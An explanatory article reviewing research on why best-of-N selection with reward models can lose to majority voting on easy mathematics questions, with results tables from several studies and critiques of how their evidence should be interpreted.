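# Why reward models can lose to majority voting on easy questions

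## Two ways to choose one answer from many

Majority voting and best-of-N selection both choose one answer from several that a language model has produced for the same question. Majority voting, also known as self-consistency, returns the most frequent final answer. Best-of-N scores each of the N responses with a reward model, a separate model that estimates a response's quality or correctness, and returns the response with the highest score.

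Best-of-N uses more information than a count of votes and often chooses better on hard questions, but it can do worse on easy ones. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) found this in *Fixing the Broken Compass*, using mathematics problems and answers written by small open models. Researchers call the model that writes the candidate answers the generator, or sometimes the policy model.

### Why one question yields many answers

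A generator writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The software then draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. Two runs on the same question can therefore draw different tokens early on, follow different lines of reasoning and reach different answers.

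Sampling temperature, written T, sets how random the draw is. The software divides every logit by T before applying softmax. If one token is three times as probable as another at T = 1, it is nine times as probable at T = 0.5 and about 1.7 times as probable at T = 2. At T = 0 the generator always takes the most probable token, so every run gives the same text and there is nothing to choose between.

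Temperature matters less on easy questions than on hard ones. In *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025) sampled small open Qwen3 models 1,024 times per question at each of twelve temperatures. The models solved easy questions with high probability at every temperature. On one hard contest problem, which asks for the number of zeros of a trigonometric function, 2 of 1,024 samples were correct at T = 0.7 and none were at T = 0.9.

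A generator's pass rate on a question is the share of its samples that are correct, and an easy question is one with a high pass rate. Difficulty depends on the generator, so a question that is easy for a large model may be hard for a small one.

The chance that a single random sample is right equals the pass rate. Choosing among several samples can be more accurate, and Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) gave the usual reason in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. A problem tends to have several valid routes to the same answer, while mistaken routes are less likely to agree with one another. The researchers drew 40 samples per question from Google's PaLM-540B and took the most common answer. This raised accuracy on a set of school arithmetic problems from 56.5%, for one response at T = 0, to 74.4%.

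Majority voting returns the correct answer when that answer gets more votes than any other single answer, even if it gets less than half of them. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that if some wrong answer is more likely than the correct one, the chance of the vote returning the correct answer shrinks to zero as the number of samples grows.

Coverage is the share of questions for which at least one sample is correct, so no method that selects among samples can score above it. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) compared coverage with selection on 128 competition mathematics problems, using the small open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Going from 100 samples per problem to 10,000 raised coverage from 82.9% to 98.44%. Over the same range, the largest improvement from any voting or reward-model rule they tried was from 40.50% to 41.41%. Bay and Yearick (2026),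 in *When More Sampling Hurts*, call the difference between coverage and selection the identifiability gap.

Coverage may overstate the gap, because it includes correct answers reached by lucky guesses. When Wu and colleagues went from 1,024 to 13,312 samples on contest problems, they got a few more correct answers, but a check of the reasoning by GPT-5 found those solutions invalid. Coverage seems more reliable on school arithmetic. Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions with correct final answers and judged the reasoning sound in over 90% of them.

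### Reward models

A reward model takes a question and a response and returns a numerical score. Developers usually build one from a language model by replacing the part that predicts the next token with a layer that outputs the score.

An outcome reward model scores a complete response once. A process reward model scores each reasoning step, and a fixed rule combines the step scores into one. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) multiplies them, treating the product as the probability that every step is correct. *ContextPRM* (2025) lists the minimum, the mean and the maximum as other options. A solution with step scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 gets 0.24 by the product, 0.3 by the minimum, 0.7 by the mean and 0.9 by the maximum, so the mean and maximum give little weight to the bad step. The product also lowers the scores of long solutions. Twenty steps at 0.95 each come to only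 0.36.

*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) surveys three common forms of training data for reward models. One is a collection of solutions marked correct or incorrect. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, marked each solution by its final answer alone, and trained a model to predict the mark. Marking solutions this way takes little work, but a solution that reaches the right number by bad reasoning counts as correct.

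Reward models can also be trained on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one better and one worse. Training pushes the better response's score above the worse one's. Because the training loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, the absolute value of a score means nothing by itself.

Process reward models need labels on individual steps. Lightman and colleagues paid people to mark steps as positive, negative or neutral, and collected about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. A cheaper method is to have a generator continue from a given step many times and record how often it reaches the correct answer. This measures how likely the step is to lead to a correct answer, which is not quite the same as whether the step itself is correct.

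### A worked example with ten samples

Suppose a generator answers an arithmetic question ten times and the correct answer is 12. Seven samples end in 12, two in 14 and one in 9. An outcome reward model gives the scores below, which are invented for illustration.

| Final answer | Votes | Scores | Highest score | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 7 | 0.80, 0.75, 0.72, 0.70, 0.68, 0.65, 0.60 | 0.80 | 4.90 |
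| 14 | 2 | 0.50, 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

Majority voting returns 12, the most common answer, without using the scores. Best-of-N returns 9 because the one response ending in 9 has the highest score of the ten. The reward model's ranking is otherwise reasonable, since it scored every correct solution above both of the 14s, but the single error at the top is enough to make best-of-N answer incorrectly.

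Weighted voting combines the two kinds of evidence by adding up the scores of all responses that share a final answer and returning the answer with the largest total, here 12. The version in Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, returns a worked solution as well, choosing the highest-scoring response with the winning answer, here the one at 0.80. Because scores lie between 0 and 1, a single response can add at most 1 to its answer's total. The 9 would win only if the seven solutions ending in 12 had an average score below about 0.13.

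That protection depends on adding the scores. Averaging them within each answer would give 0.70 for 12 and 0.93 for 9, and the rare answer would win again. Wang and colleagues tried both methods on PaLM-540B, using the generator's own probability for each response, adjusted for length, instead of a reward-model score. Summing got 74.1% of the school arithmetic problems right, and averaging got 22.1%.

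Weighted voting also depends on the scale of the scores. Subtracting 1 from every score in the table doesn't affect best-of-N, because the ranking stays the same, but the totals become −2.10 for 12, −1.15 for 14 and −0.07 for 9, so weighted voting now returns 9. A reward model trained on pairs could produce either set of scores, because the score differences between responses are the same in both. Li and colleagues rescale the scores before adding them, and some such step is necessary whenever scores can be negative.

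The 9 in this example is a rare answer, meaning a final answer that appears in few of the samples for a question. Rare answers can be correct, and the main argument for using a reward model is that it can pick out a correct solution that the generator seldom produces. If 9 had been correct, best-of-N would have been the only one of the three rules to choose it.

Drawing more samples raises the chance of finding a correct response, but also the chance of finding a wrong one that the reward model scores too highly. Overoptimisation means selecting so hard for a proxy score that true quality levels off or falls. Cobbe and colleagues found an early example, in which the accuracy of a 6-billion-parameter verifier (their word for a reward model) improved up to about 400 samples per problem and then declined.

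### Voting needs comparable answers

A vote is possible only if a program can tell when two responses give the same answer. Wang and colleagues state that the final answer must come from a fixed set. Arithmetic and multiple-choice questions meet this condition easily. Algebra is harder because 1/√3 and √3/3 are the same number, but a program that compares characters would count them as different answers. Chen, Koenig and Dilkina (2025), in *Iterative Deepening Sampling for Large Language Models*, note that the usual remedy is software that checks pairs of expressions for equivalence. With 100 responses, that can mean up to 4,950 comparisons, and the checking sometimes takes as long as generating the responses.

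Essays and open-ended advice have no final answer to extract. Ten essays on one subject will normally be ten different texts, so each gets one vote and majority voting can't choose between them. Weighted voting doesn't solve this, because each total would contain only one score, which makes the method the same as best-of-N. Best-of-N still works because it compares responses only by score. Wang and colleagues suggest that voting could extend to open-ended text given a good measure of whether two responses agree or contradict each other, but that measure would be imperfect too, like the reward model.

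This is partly why nearly all the evidence comparing majority voting with reward models comes from mathematics, where answers are short and a program can grade them.

### The test sets

A handful of public question sets recur throughout this research.

- GSM8K consists of about 8,500 school arithmetic word problems, each taking two to eight steps. Cobbe and colleagues intended a bright middle-school pupil to be able to solve all of them.
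- MATH, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, has 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, with difficulty levels from 1 to 5.
- MATH-500 is a subset of 500 MATH test problems. Lightman and colleagues kept these back for evaluation after moving the other 4,500 test problems into their training data.
- OlympiadBench is a collection of 8,476 olympiad-level problems in mathematics and physics, according to *OlympiadBench* (2024). Some studies use only part of it, such as the 675 mathematics problems in *Optimizing Reasoning Efficiency through Prompt Difficulty Prediction* (2025).
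- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a hard high-school contest with 30 problems a year, all with integer answers.
- HMMT, the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament, is harder still, and its February contest also supplies 30 problems.
- GPQA has 448 four-way multiple-choice questions in graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry. Experts in the relevant field get 65% right and skilled non-experts with web access 34%, as *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports. Many studies use the hardest 198, known as GPQA Diamond.

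The levels in MATH reflect how hard a problem is for people, compared with other problems in the same subject. Level 1 marks the easiest problems in prealgebra and also the easiest in precalculus. These levels may not match a generator's pass rate, so a result about "easy" questions can depend on whether a study measured difficulty by level or by pass rate.

A question set's difficulty also depends on the generator. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *MathArena*, describe GSM8K and MATH as largely saturated, meaning that recent models answer nearly every question correctly. They measured GPT-5 at 95.0% on the 2025 AIME and 88.3% on that year's HMMT, ahead of the top 1% of human entrants on both. The AIME is harder for small open models. In the experiments by Wu and colleagues, with 1,024 samples per question at T = 0.6, Qwen3-4B had a coverage of 95.5% on MATH-500 but only 60.0%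 on the 2025 AIME. The generator produced no correct answer for twelve of the thirty AIME problems, so no selection rule could have returned one.

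## What the experiments found on easy questions

Most of the evidence that reward models lose to majority voting on easy questions comes from a study by Li and colleagues. They posted it in March 2025 as *Rewarding Curse* and presented a revised version, *Fixing the Broken Compass*, at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026.

The experiments began with an overall comparison of best-of-N and majority voting on MATH-500. Six open generators with 3 to 14 billion parameters answered every question ten times, and four reward models each picked what they scored as the best of the ten responses. For most generators, best-of-N improved on majority voting by less than five percentage points. With the smallest generator, Qwen2.5-3B, all four reward models did worse than majority voting.

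The researchers sorted the questions by pass rate, estimated from ten samples per question, to see where the reward models helped and where they hurt. Level 1, the easiest, contains questions that the generator got right nine or ten times, and level 5 contains those it got right once or never. The paper calls the levels quantiles, but they are fixed ranges of pass rate, so they contain very different numbers of questions. Ten samples also give only a rough estimate of the pass rate. A question with a true pass rate of 70% has about a 15% chance of landing in level 1, and one with a true pass rate of 20% has about a 38% chance of landing in level 5.

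For this part of the study, Li and colleagues used only the two reward models that had performed best, both from Skywork. One is an outcome reward model with 8 billion parameters, and the other is a process reward model with 7 billion. The most detailed results use Qwen2.5-3B as the generator. That was the generator with which every reward model had lost to voting overall, so the losses below may be larger than with most generators.

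### Results on MATH-500

The table gives the percentage of questions each method answered correctly with 128 samples per question. The figures in brackets are differences from majority voting, recomputed from the accuracies because the paper misprints one difference (the outcome model's loss at level 3 is 10.8 points, not 9.8).

| Level | Questions | Majority voting | Best-of-128, process reward model | Best-of-128, outcome reward model |
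|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 163 | 98.8 | 88.3 (−10.5) | 99.4 (+0.6) |
| 2 | 83 | 98.8 | 71.1 (−27.7) | 92.8 (−6.0) |
| 3 | 56 | 80.4 | 78.6 (−1.8) | 69.6 (−10.8) |
| 4 | 65 | 49.2 | 53.8 (+4.6) | 58.5 (+9.3) |
| 5 (hardest) | 133 | 5.3 | 21.8 (+16.5) | 17.3 (+12.0) |
| All | 500 | 65.4 | 62.2 (−3.2) | 67.8 (+2.4) |

The process reward model does badly on easier questions, especially at level 2, where it missed 24 of 83 questions and majority voting missed one. The outcome reward model has less trouble, getting one more question right than voting at level 1 but falling behind at levels 2 and 3. Both reward models beat voting at levels 4 and 5.

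"Worse on easy questions" is a fair description of levels 1 to 3 taken together, but neither model has its largest loss at the easiest level.

Losing on easy questions means only that a reward model does worse than majority voting there. Best-of-N is still far more accurate on easy questions than on hard ones, as the columns show, and *Scaling Evaluation-time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) reports the same for evaluators that reason in text before scoring. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that language models acting as verifiers recognise correct responses more reliably as problems get easier, but that their ability to catch wrong responses has no predictable relationship with difficulty. So a reward model may accept most correct solutions to an easy question and still accept an occasional wrong one.

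Li and colleagues ran a second version with 32 samples per question and two generators, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama3.1-8B. Best-of-N again did worse than majority voting on the easiest questions and better on the hardest. It also lost on easy questions when the questions were sorted by human difficulty labels.

### GSM8K and OlympiadBench

The process reward model did much better in the same experiment on 500 school arithmetic problems from GSM8K, again with Qwen2.5-3B and 128 samples.

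| Level | Questions | Majority voting | Best-of-128, process reward model | Best-of-128, outcome reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 356 | 99.7 | 98.3 (−1.4) | 98.0 (−1.7) |
| 2 | 31 | 96.8 | 100.0 (+3.2) | 87.1 (−9.7) |
| 3 | 25 | 80.0 | 96.0 (+16.0) | 72.0 (−8.0) |
| 4 | 26 | 34.6 | 57.7 (+23.1) | 65.4 (+30.8) |
| 5 (hardest) | 62 | 3.2 | 30.6 (+27.4) | 12.9 (+9.7) |
| All | 500 | 83.2 | 87.8 (+4.6) | 83.8 (+0.6) |

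Here the process reward model lost to majority voting only at level 1, by five questions out of 356, and won at every other level. At level 2 it got all 31 questions right. The same reward model, scoring the same generator's work on MATH-500 questions in the same pass-rate range, got 29% of them wrong, so pass rate alone doesn't determine whether a reward model will do worse than majority voting. The outcome reward model performed much as it did on MATH-500, losing at the first three levels and winning at the last two.

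The OlympiadBench experiment used 200 questions, with 32 samples per question. There were 31 questions in level 1, 15 in level 2, 14 in level 3, 10 in level 4 and 130 in level 5. The process reward model tied with voting at levels 1, 2 and 4, and answered two more questions correctly at level 3 and eight more at level 5. Overall, it scored 35.5%, against 30.5% for voting. (The paper prints 34.0% for the process reward model's total, which doesn't match its own figures for the five levels.) The outcome reward model tied with voting at level 1 but scored 80% at level 2, where voting scored 100%, a difference of only three questions.

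The process reward model falls far behind majority voting on easy questions in one of the three sets, MATH-500. The outcome reward model's losses are smaller but more consistent, and it trails voting at level 2 in all three sets, by 6.0, 9.7 and 20.0 points.

### How much could be chance

Some of the differences mean very little because the bins are so small. The outcome reward model's lead at MATH-500 level 1 comes from a single question, as does its ten-point loss at OlympiadBench level 4.

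Two of the reward models' losses to majority voting are harder to explain by chance. Across levels 1 and 2 of MATH-500, voting got 243 of 246 questions right and the process reward model got 203. On the level 2 questions from all three sets combined, voting got 127 of 129 right and the outcome reward model got 116.

The overall scores are much less reliable. When Li and colleagues ran best-of-N five times on MATH with Qwen2.5-3B and the process reward model, its accuracy ranged from 61% to 70%. For best-of-N with the outcome reward model and 128 samples, they report 67.8% in one table and 63% in another. Majority voting scores about 65% in both tables, so best-of-N wins in the first and loses in the second.

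Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues (2025), in *Majority of the Bests*, give a reason to expect such swings. They used the same generator with ArmoRM, one of the four reward models in Li and colleagues' first comparison, on 500 multiple-choice mathematics questions. For each question they estimated the chance that best-of-64 would pick the right answer from a fresh set of 64 samples. On about 175 questions the chance was between 10% and 90%, so a new draw could easily turn a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse. They expect this instability to be greater on harder questions. If they are right, the scores at levels 1 and 2 should be steadier than the totals, but Li and colleagues report only totals for their five repeated runs.

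### Why averages hide the losses

The outcome reward model answered 11 fewer GSM8K questions correctly than majority voting at levels 1 to 3 and 14 more at levels 4 and 5. These differences nearly cancel out in the bottom row of the GSM8K table, where the reward model scores 83.8% and voting scores 83.2%. The table below gives this comparison for every combination, with percentages converted back into numbers of questions.

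| Test set and reward model | Lost at levels where voting is ahead | Gained at levels where best-of-N is ahead | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, process | 41 | 25 | −16 |
| MATH-500, outcome | 11 | 23 | +12 |
| GSM8K, process | 5 | 28 | +23 |
| GSM8K, outcome | 11 | 14 | +3 |
| OlympiadBench, process | 0 | 10 | +10 |
| OlympiadBench, outcome | 4 | 6 | +2 |

Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, call it a rescue when replacing the majority answer turns a wrong answer right, and a regression when it turns a right answer wrong. The change in accuracy is rescues minus regressions, divided by the number of questions, so very different mixtures of the two can produce the same change. They tested methods other than reward models, including one that replaced the majority answer when enough of eight generated programs agreed on another. Requiring five programs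 to agree raised accuracy by 2.15 points, with 0.67 regressions per hundred cases. Requiring six raised it by 2.59 points, with no regressions.

The losses and gains in the table are minimum counts of regressions and rescues, because a regression and a rescue at the same difficulty level cancel out. On MATH-500, the process reward model caused at least 41 regressions and 25 rescues. It changed whether the answer was right on at least 66 of the 500 questions, although the number of correct answers fell by only 16.

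The total also depends heavily on the test set's mix of difficulty levels. Suppose the process reward model differed from voting at each level by the same amount as on MATH-500. With GSM8K's mix, where 71% of the questions are in level 1, it would score 6.9 points below voting. With OlympiadBench's mix, where 65% are in level 5, it would score 7.2 points above. Two research groups could therefore test the same reward model with the same generator and correctly report opposite results for their own test sets.

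Averages can also hide damage done by voting. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) compared a majority vote with a single sample for small Qwen and Llama models on 198 hard science problems. Voting raised the Qwen model's average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% but lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the problems. For the Llama model, the average rose from 27.3% to 31.3%, and voting hurt 65.7% of the problems. The averages rose because a few very large gains, of up to 70 points on a single problem, outweighed the many losses.

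### Tree search

Li and colleagues tested whether using the reward model during generation would avoid the problem. They used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of partial solutions, tries several continuations at each point and devotes more computation to branches that have led to high scores. Each pass that extends the tree and evaluates the result is called a rollout.

The researchers ran a search with 32 rollouts on each of 200 questions. They compared choosing the solution with the highest reward-model score with taking a majority vote over the solutions the search found. Choosing by score did somewhat better than best-of-N but still worse than ordinary majority voting at levels 1 and 2. Voting over the search results did better than choosing by score on easy questions and worse on hard ones.

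Both versions used the reward model to guide the search and differed only in the last step. That difference was enough to reproduce the pattern, which suggests that much of the harm on easy questions comes from choosing the answer with the top score.

Whether tree search helps overall is less clear. In Li and colleagues' main comparison on MATH, tree search with 16 rollouts and the process reward model scored 70.6% using Qwen2.5-3B, against 61.2% for best-of-32. Using Llama3.1-8B, it did worse than best-of-32, at 57.0% against 62.0%. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) found that search guided by a process reward model did not improve on best-of-N, despite using more compute. The search relied on the process reward model to score partial solutions, and those scores became less reliable the further a partial solution was from its end.

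### Later comparisons

The most similar later experiment kept the questions fixed and changed the generator. In *The Majority is not always right*, Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) tested two sizes of Qwen3 on four sets of contest problems, the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME and HMMT. They ran the smaller model with and without its "thinking" mode, which reasons at length before giving a solution. Each method chose from eight solutions, and the reward models were the 7- and 72-billion-parameter versions of AceMath. These are the results on AIME 2025 with the larger reward model.

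| Generator | Single sample | Majority voting | Best-of-8 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, no thinking | 10.00 | 15.42 | 18.62 | +3.20 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, thinking | 35.68 | 45.89 | 40.35 | −5.54 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 69.27 | 78.70 | 69.57 | −9.13 |

As problems become easier for the generator, best-of-N selection with a reward model goes from beating majority voting to losing to it. With the strongest generator, a reward model nine times its size gave almost no improvement over a single random sample. Results from the other contests mostly follow the same pattern. Across both reward models and all four contests, best-of-N beat voting in seven of eight comparisons for the weakest generator, one of eight for the middle one and none of eight for the strongest.

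However, other things besides difficulty also change down the table. Thinking mode may alter how the solutions are written as well as how often they are right, and the change in writing could affect a reward model's scores. The comparison between the two thinking generators is cleaner, but its results are mixed. With the larger reward model, best-of-N did worse relative to voting on three contests when the generator was stronger, but on AIME 2024 its deficit shrank from 11.3 points to 1.3. These figures are also averages over whole contests, and each contest will contain some problems that are easy for the generator and others that it almost never solves.

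*Best-of-∞* (2025), which studies majority voting with very large numbers of samples, also reports no particular advantage from reward models, but it does not break down its results by difficulty.

*Joint Consistency* (2026) groups contest problems by pass rate, but the method it tests is a vote that also uses a language-model judge's opinions, not best-of-N. On a group of 20 fairly easy questions, with an average pass rate of 90.5%, that method and the two alternatives to it all scored 100%. Using evidence beyond the vote count therefore doesn't necessarily lower accuracy on easy questions, at least when the method still uses the votes.

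### The same reward models score well on benchmarks

Li and colleagues reported their two reward models' scores on two standard benchmarks to show that they had not picked poor models. The scores are stronger evidence of this for one model than for the other.

RewardBench presents two responses to the same prompt and checks whether the reward model gives the better one a higher score. The Skywork outcome reward model scored 93.1 overall and 96.7 in the reasoning category. A January 2024 version of GPT-4 scored 84.3 and 86.9. By this measure the Skywork model was strong for its time, but it still lost to majority voting on level 2 questions in all three test sets.

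The process reward model has a weaker record. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first mistake in a worked solution, it averaged 42.1 over four sets of problems, while Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a general-purpose model not trained as a reward model, averaged 52.7. The process reward model scored higher on GSM8K solutions (70.8) than on MATH solutions (53.6), which fits its better results against majority voting on GSM8K. But it scored only 22.9 on OlympiadBench, where best-of-N with this model did not fall behind voting at any level. ProcessBench scores are therefore at best a loose guide to how well the model selects answers.

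Part of the reason may be that a benchmark can measure how well a scorer separates correct from incorrect responses across a whole collection of problems, rather than within each problem. *Why Deterministic PRM Guidance Underperforms in Discrete Diffusion Reasoning* (2026) proves that a scorer can be almost perfect on the first measure and still choose no better than at random within each problem. For example, a scorer might give every response to an easy problem the same high score and every response to a hard problem the same low score. It would do very well overall because most correct responses come from easy problems, but it couldn't choose between two responses to the same problem.

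That can't explain the gap on RewardBench, where both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so such a scorer would only produce ties. The gap there more likely comes from how the wrong responses are chosen. The benchmark's builders picked one wrong response for each pair in advance, whereas in best-of-128 the reward model has to score every mistake the generator makes, including the rare answers that Li and colleagues say cause much of the failure.

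## First explanation: reward models misjudge rare answers

Li and colleagues trace the failure to the responses that reward models learn from. The training data consists mainly of pairs of one correct and one incorrect response, and a few pairs can show only a small part of what a generator might write. Suppose a generator makes a certain mistake in 1% of its responses to a question. The chance that the mistake appears at least once is 2% in two responses and 72% in 128. In best-of-128, the reward model therefore has to score mistakes that were rare or absent in its training data, and it may score some of them far too high.

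As in the ten-sample example, one such score can decide best-of-N without affecting the majority vote. This difference should matter most on easy questions, where the correct answer is common and wrong answers tend to be rare. It should also grow with the number of samples, which would explain why best-of-N stops improving even as coverage rises.

The researchers report that, among wrong responses, reward models usually give the highest scores to answers that appear only a few times. They call this the inverse long-tail phenomenon, where the long tail is the many such rare answers.

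### Correct choices that turn wrong

Li and colleagues counted how often the selected answer to a question changed from correct to incorrect as the number of samples grew. These changes became more common with more samples under every method, and selection by reward model produced more of them than voting did. In some of the questions they examined individually, a new wrong response received the highest score and displaced a correct one.

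Accuracy changed little over the same range. On MATH, best-of-N with the outcome reward model scored 64% with 16 samples, 67% with 32, 66% with 64 and 63% with 128. Voting stayed at 64% or 65%. If many choices changed from correct to incorrect while accuracy stayed nearly the same, almost as many must have changed from incorrect to correct.

A scorer with no preference for rare answers would also behave that way. If a scorer assigns scores at random on a question with a pass rate of 80%, then after the number of samples doubles, there is a 50% chance that an added response has the top score. Each doubling therefore changes the choice from correct to incorrect 8% of the time (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2), and from incorrect to correct equally often. A vote on the same question would almost never change, because the correct answer has a large lead. So the higher count under reward models shows that their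 choices are less stable than a vote, but it gives no particular reason to blame rare answers.

### How rare the highest-scored wrong answers are

The most direct evidence comes from a count Li and colleagues made over 500 questions. For each question, they took the wrong response with the highest reward-model score and counted how many samples shared its final answer. On the vast majority of questions, fewer than five did. (A later passage in the paper says it was usually fewer than three, with 128 samples.) Common wrong answers seldom had the highest score. They made the same count for tree search.

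This result is hard to interpret without knowing how rare wrong answers usually are, and the paper's text does not compare it with chance. Suppose a generator gives 100 correct responses and 28 wrong ones, with one wrong answer appearing 6 times, another 4 times, and 18 more once each. A scorer that picked one of the 28 wrong responses at random would choose an answer appearing fewer than five times in 22 of 28 cases (79%), and one appearing fewer than three times in 18 of 28 (64%). In this example, a scorer would therefore choose mostly rare answers even if rarity had no effect on its choices.

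Even the 79% baseline may be too low, because solutions that reach the same wrong answer often share the same mistake, and a reward model may give them similar scores. If all six copies of the most common wrong answer had exactly the same score, they would have no better chance of reaching the top than a single response. The example has 20 different wrong answers, 19 of which appear fewer than five times, so the baseline would rise to 95%.

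On the easiest questions, the count carries almost no information. If 124 of 128 responses are correct, no wrong answer can appear more than four times, regardless of the reward model. For Qwen2.5-3B, about a third of MATH-500 questions are nearly this easy.

Hard questions could provide better evidence. On a question with 120 wrong responses, where one answer appears 60 times, another 30 times and 30 others once each, a random scorer would pick a rare answer only 25% of the time. If the wrong answer the reward model scored highest were still rare on most questions like that, chance would be a poor explanation. Li and colleagues' count includes both easy and hard questions, so a real preference for rare answers may explain part of it, but the combined figure can't show how much.

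Researchers could separate the two possibilities using the same responses and scores. They could shuffle the scores among the wrong responses to each question, record how often the top score landed on a rare answer, and repeat this many times. If the reward model tends to give rare answers higher scores, the count from the original scores would be well above the shuffled counts. Because solutions with the same answer may get similar scores, researchers could also average the scores for each wrong answer and check whether the average falls as the number of copies rises. Unlike the highest score, the average doesn't tend to rise just because an answer has more copies.

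A separate analysis of the questions that best-of-N gets wrong would also help. The published count includes the highest-scored wrong response to every question, even when a correct response scored higher and best-of-N returned the right answer.

### Temperature and scattered mistakes

Varying the sampling temperature is another way to test the hypothesis. Li and colleagues found that best-of-N became steadily less accurate for both generators they tried as they raised the temperature. Majority voting and coverage declined only above a temperature of about 0.9.

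Li and colleagues then used entropy to measure how scattered the wrong answers were. Entropy is 0 bits for eight copies of one wrong answer and 3 bits for eight different ones. Across 16 samples on each of 200 questions, it rose gradually with temperature. They conclude that higher temperatures produce more wrong answers that are rare, which the reward model fails to tell apart from correct ones.

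The stable coverage means that correct responses were still available at the higher temperatures and that best-of-N was failing to choose them. But temperature can change the number of wrong responses as well as their variety. Suppose a higher temperature lowers the pass rate on a question from 70% to 55%. A random scorer's accuracy would fall by the same 15 points, because its choice is as good as a single sample. Voting would still be correct nearly every time, and coverage would hardly change. The entropy could also rise, because a larger number of wrong answers can vary more.

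A cleaner experiment would keep the number of correct responses to each question the same at every temperature. If best-of-N still got worse as the wrong answers became more scattered, there would be much stronger evidence that reward models misjudge rare answers.

Tree search raises a similar problem. It was most accurate with trees of moderate width and became less accurate when it tried more branches at each step. Li and colleagues attribute the fall to excessive diversity, but a wider tree also gives the reward model more candidates that it could score wrongly.

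### What reward models respond to

The reward models in these experiments score one response at a time, without access to the other samples, so they can't detect that an answer is rare. If rare wrong answers do get unusually high scores, the cause must be something in the text of those responses.

In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) investigated what drives reward models' scores by changing the text the models receive. They removed the question, removed half of the solution, or paired the solution with a different question. The table shows the effect on best-of-N accuracy, averaged over four sets of mathematics problems. The Skywork model is the same 7-billion-parameter process reward model that Li and colleagues used. Here it chooses among 16 responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The RLHFlow model is an outcome reward model that chooses among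 8 responses from a much weaker generator, a 1-billion-parameter Llama.

| Text given to the reward model | Skywork, best-of-16 | RLHFlow, best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|
| Question and full solution | 67.4 | 35.2 |
| Solution without the question | 67.2 | 32.2 |
| Question, second half of solution | 66.4 | 32.2 |
| Question, first half of solution | 64.5 | 32.6 |
| Solution with a different question | 64.7 | 24.0 |
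| (One response, no reward model) | 64.4 | 24.8 |

Without the question, the Skywork model kept nearly all of its advantage over a single response. The RLHFlow model lost 3.0 of its 10.4 points. With the wrong question, both models lost nearly all of their advantage or more.

Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mostly judge whether a solution is consistent with itself and with the question, and do little to check that it solves the problem. The results support a weaker version of this. Solutions often restate the facts they use, so a reward model can judge much of the reasoning without seeing the question. Removing the question also changed how a smaller Skywork model ranked the responses, which the average accuracy in the table doesn't show. On MATH-500, the correlation between the rankings with and without the question stayed below about 0.65, where 1 would mean an identical order.

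A preference for consistency could produce high scores for rare wrong answers on easy questions. Suppose a problem says that Ann has three times as many apples as Ben, and one response out of 128 treats this as three more apples than Ben. Its final answer is rare because the generator seldom misreads such a simple sentence. The rest of the solution may be clear and free of errors, and it uses the same numbers as the question, so it may get a high score because it is coherent. It would presumably score just as high if half the samples made the same mistake.

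*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) also provides some evidence against a general preference for unusual responses. It compared the scores ten reward models gave to individual words with how common those words are in English. When the prompt asked for the best thing, more common words tended to score higher in all ten models. The same was true of eight models when the prompt said "greatest" and seven when it said "worst". This is only a weak objection to Li and colleagues' claim, because a common word is very different from a common answer to a mathematics problem.

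The last step of a solution seems to strongly influence the score from the Skywork process reward model. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* that the model gave its lowest step score to the final step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40% of responses. When a solution's score is the product or minimum of its step scores, the lowest step score influences it most. A process reward model can then behave much like an outcome reward model, with the earlier reasoning counting for less.

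### Unfamiliar mistakes and flawed labels

Li and colleagues' explanation depends on rare answers coming from unfamiliar responses, but they don't always. A solution may follow a standard method and then calculate 7 × 8 as 54, giving an answer that no other sample shares, even though most of its text would resemble solutions in the training data. A frequent wrong answer may also come from reasoning that the training data lacks.

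That is especially likely when the training responses came from a different generator. *Retrieval-Augmented Process Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes unfamiliar questions from unfamiliar steps and notes that generators of different families and sizes reason differently. If a generator's usual style is rare in the reward model's training data, even that generator's most common answers may get unreliable scores.

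Training on a wider range of mistakes seems to help. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) describes training a generator to write errors that a process reward model would miss, while training the reward model to catch them. This raised accuracy by an average of 3.4 percentage points over the best competing process reward model, and by 5.3 points on tasks unlike those in the training data. The larger gain on unfamiliar tasks fits Li and colleagues' account of training data, but it doesn't show that mistakes leading to rare answers are the hardest to catch.

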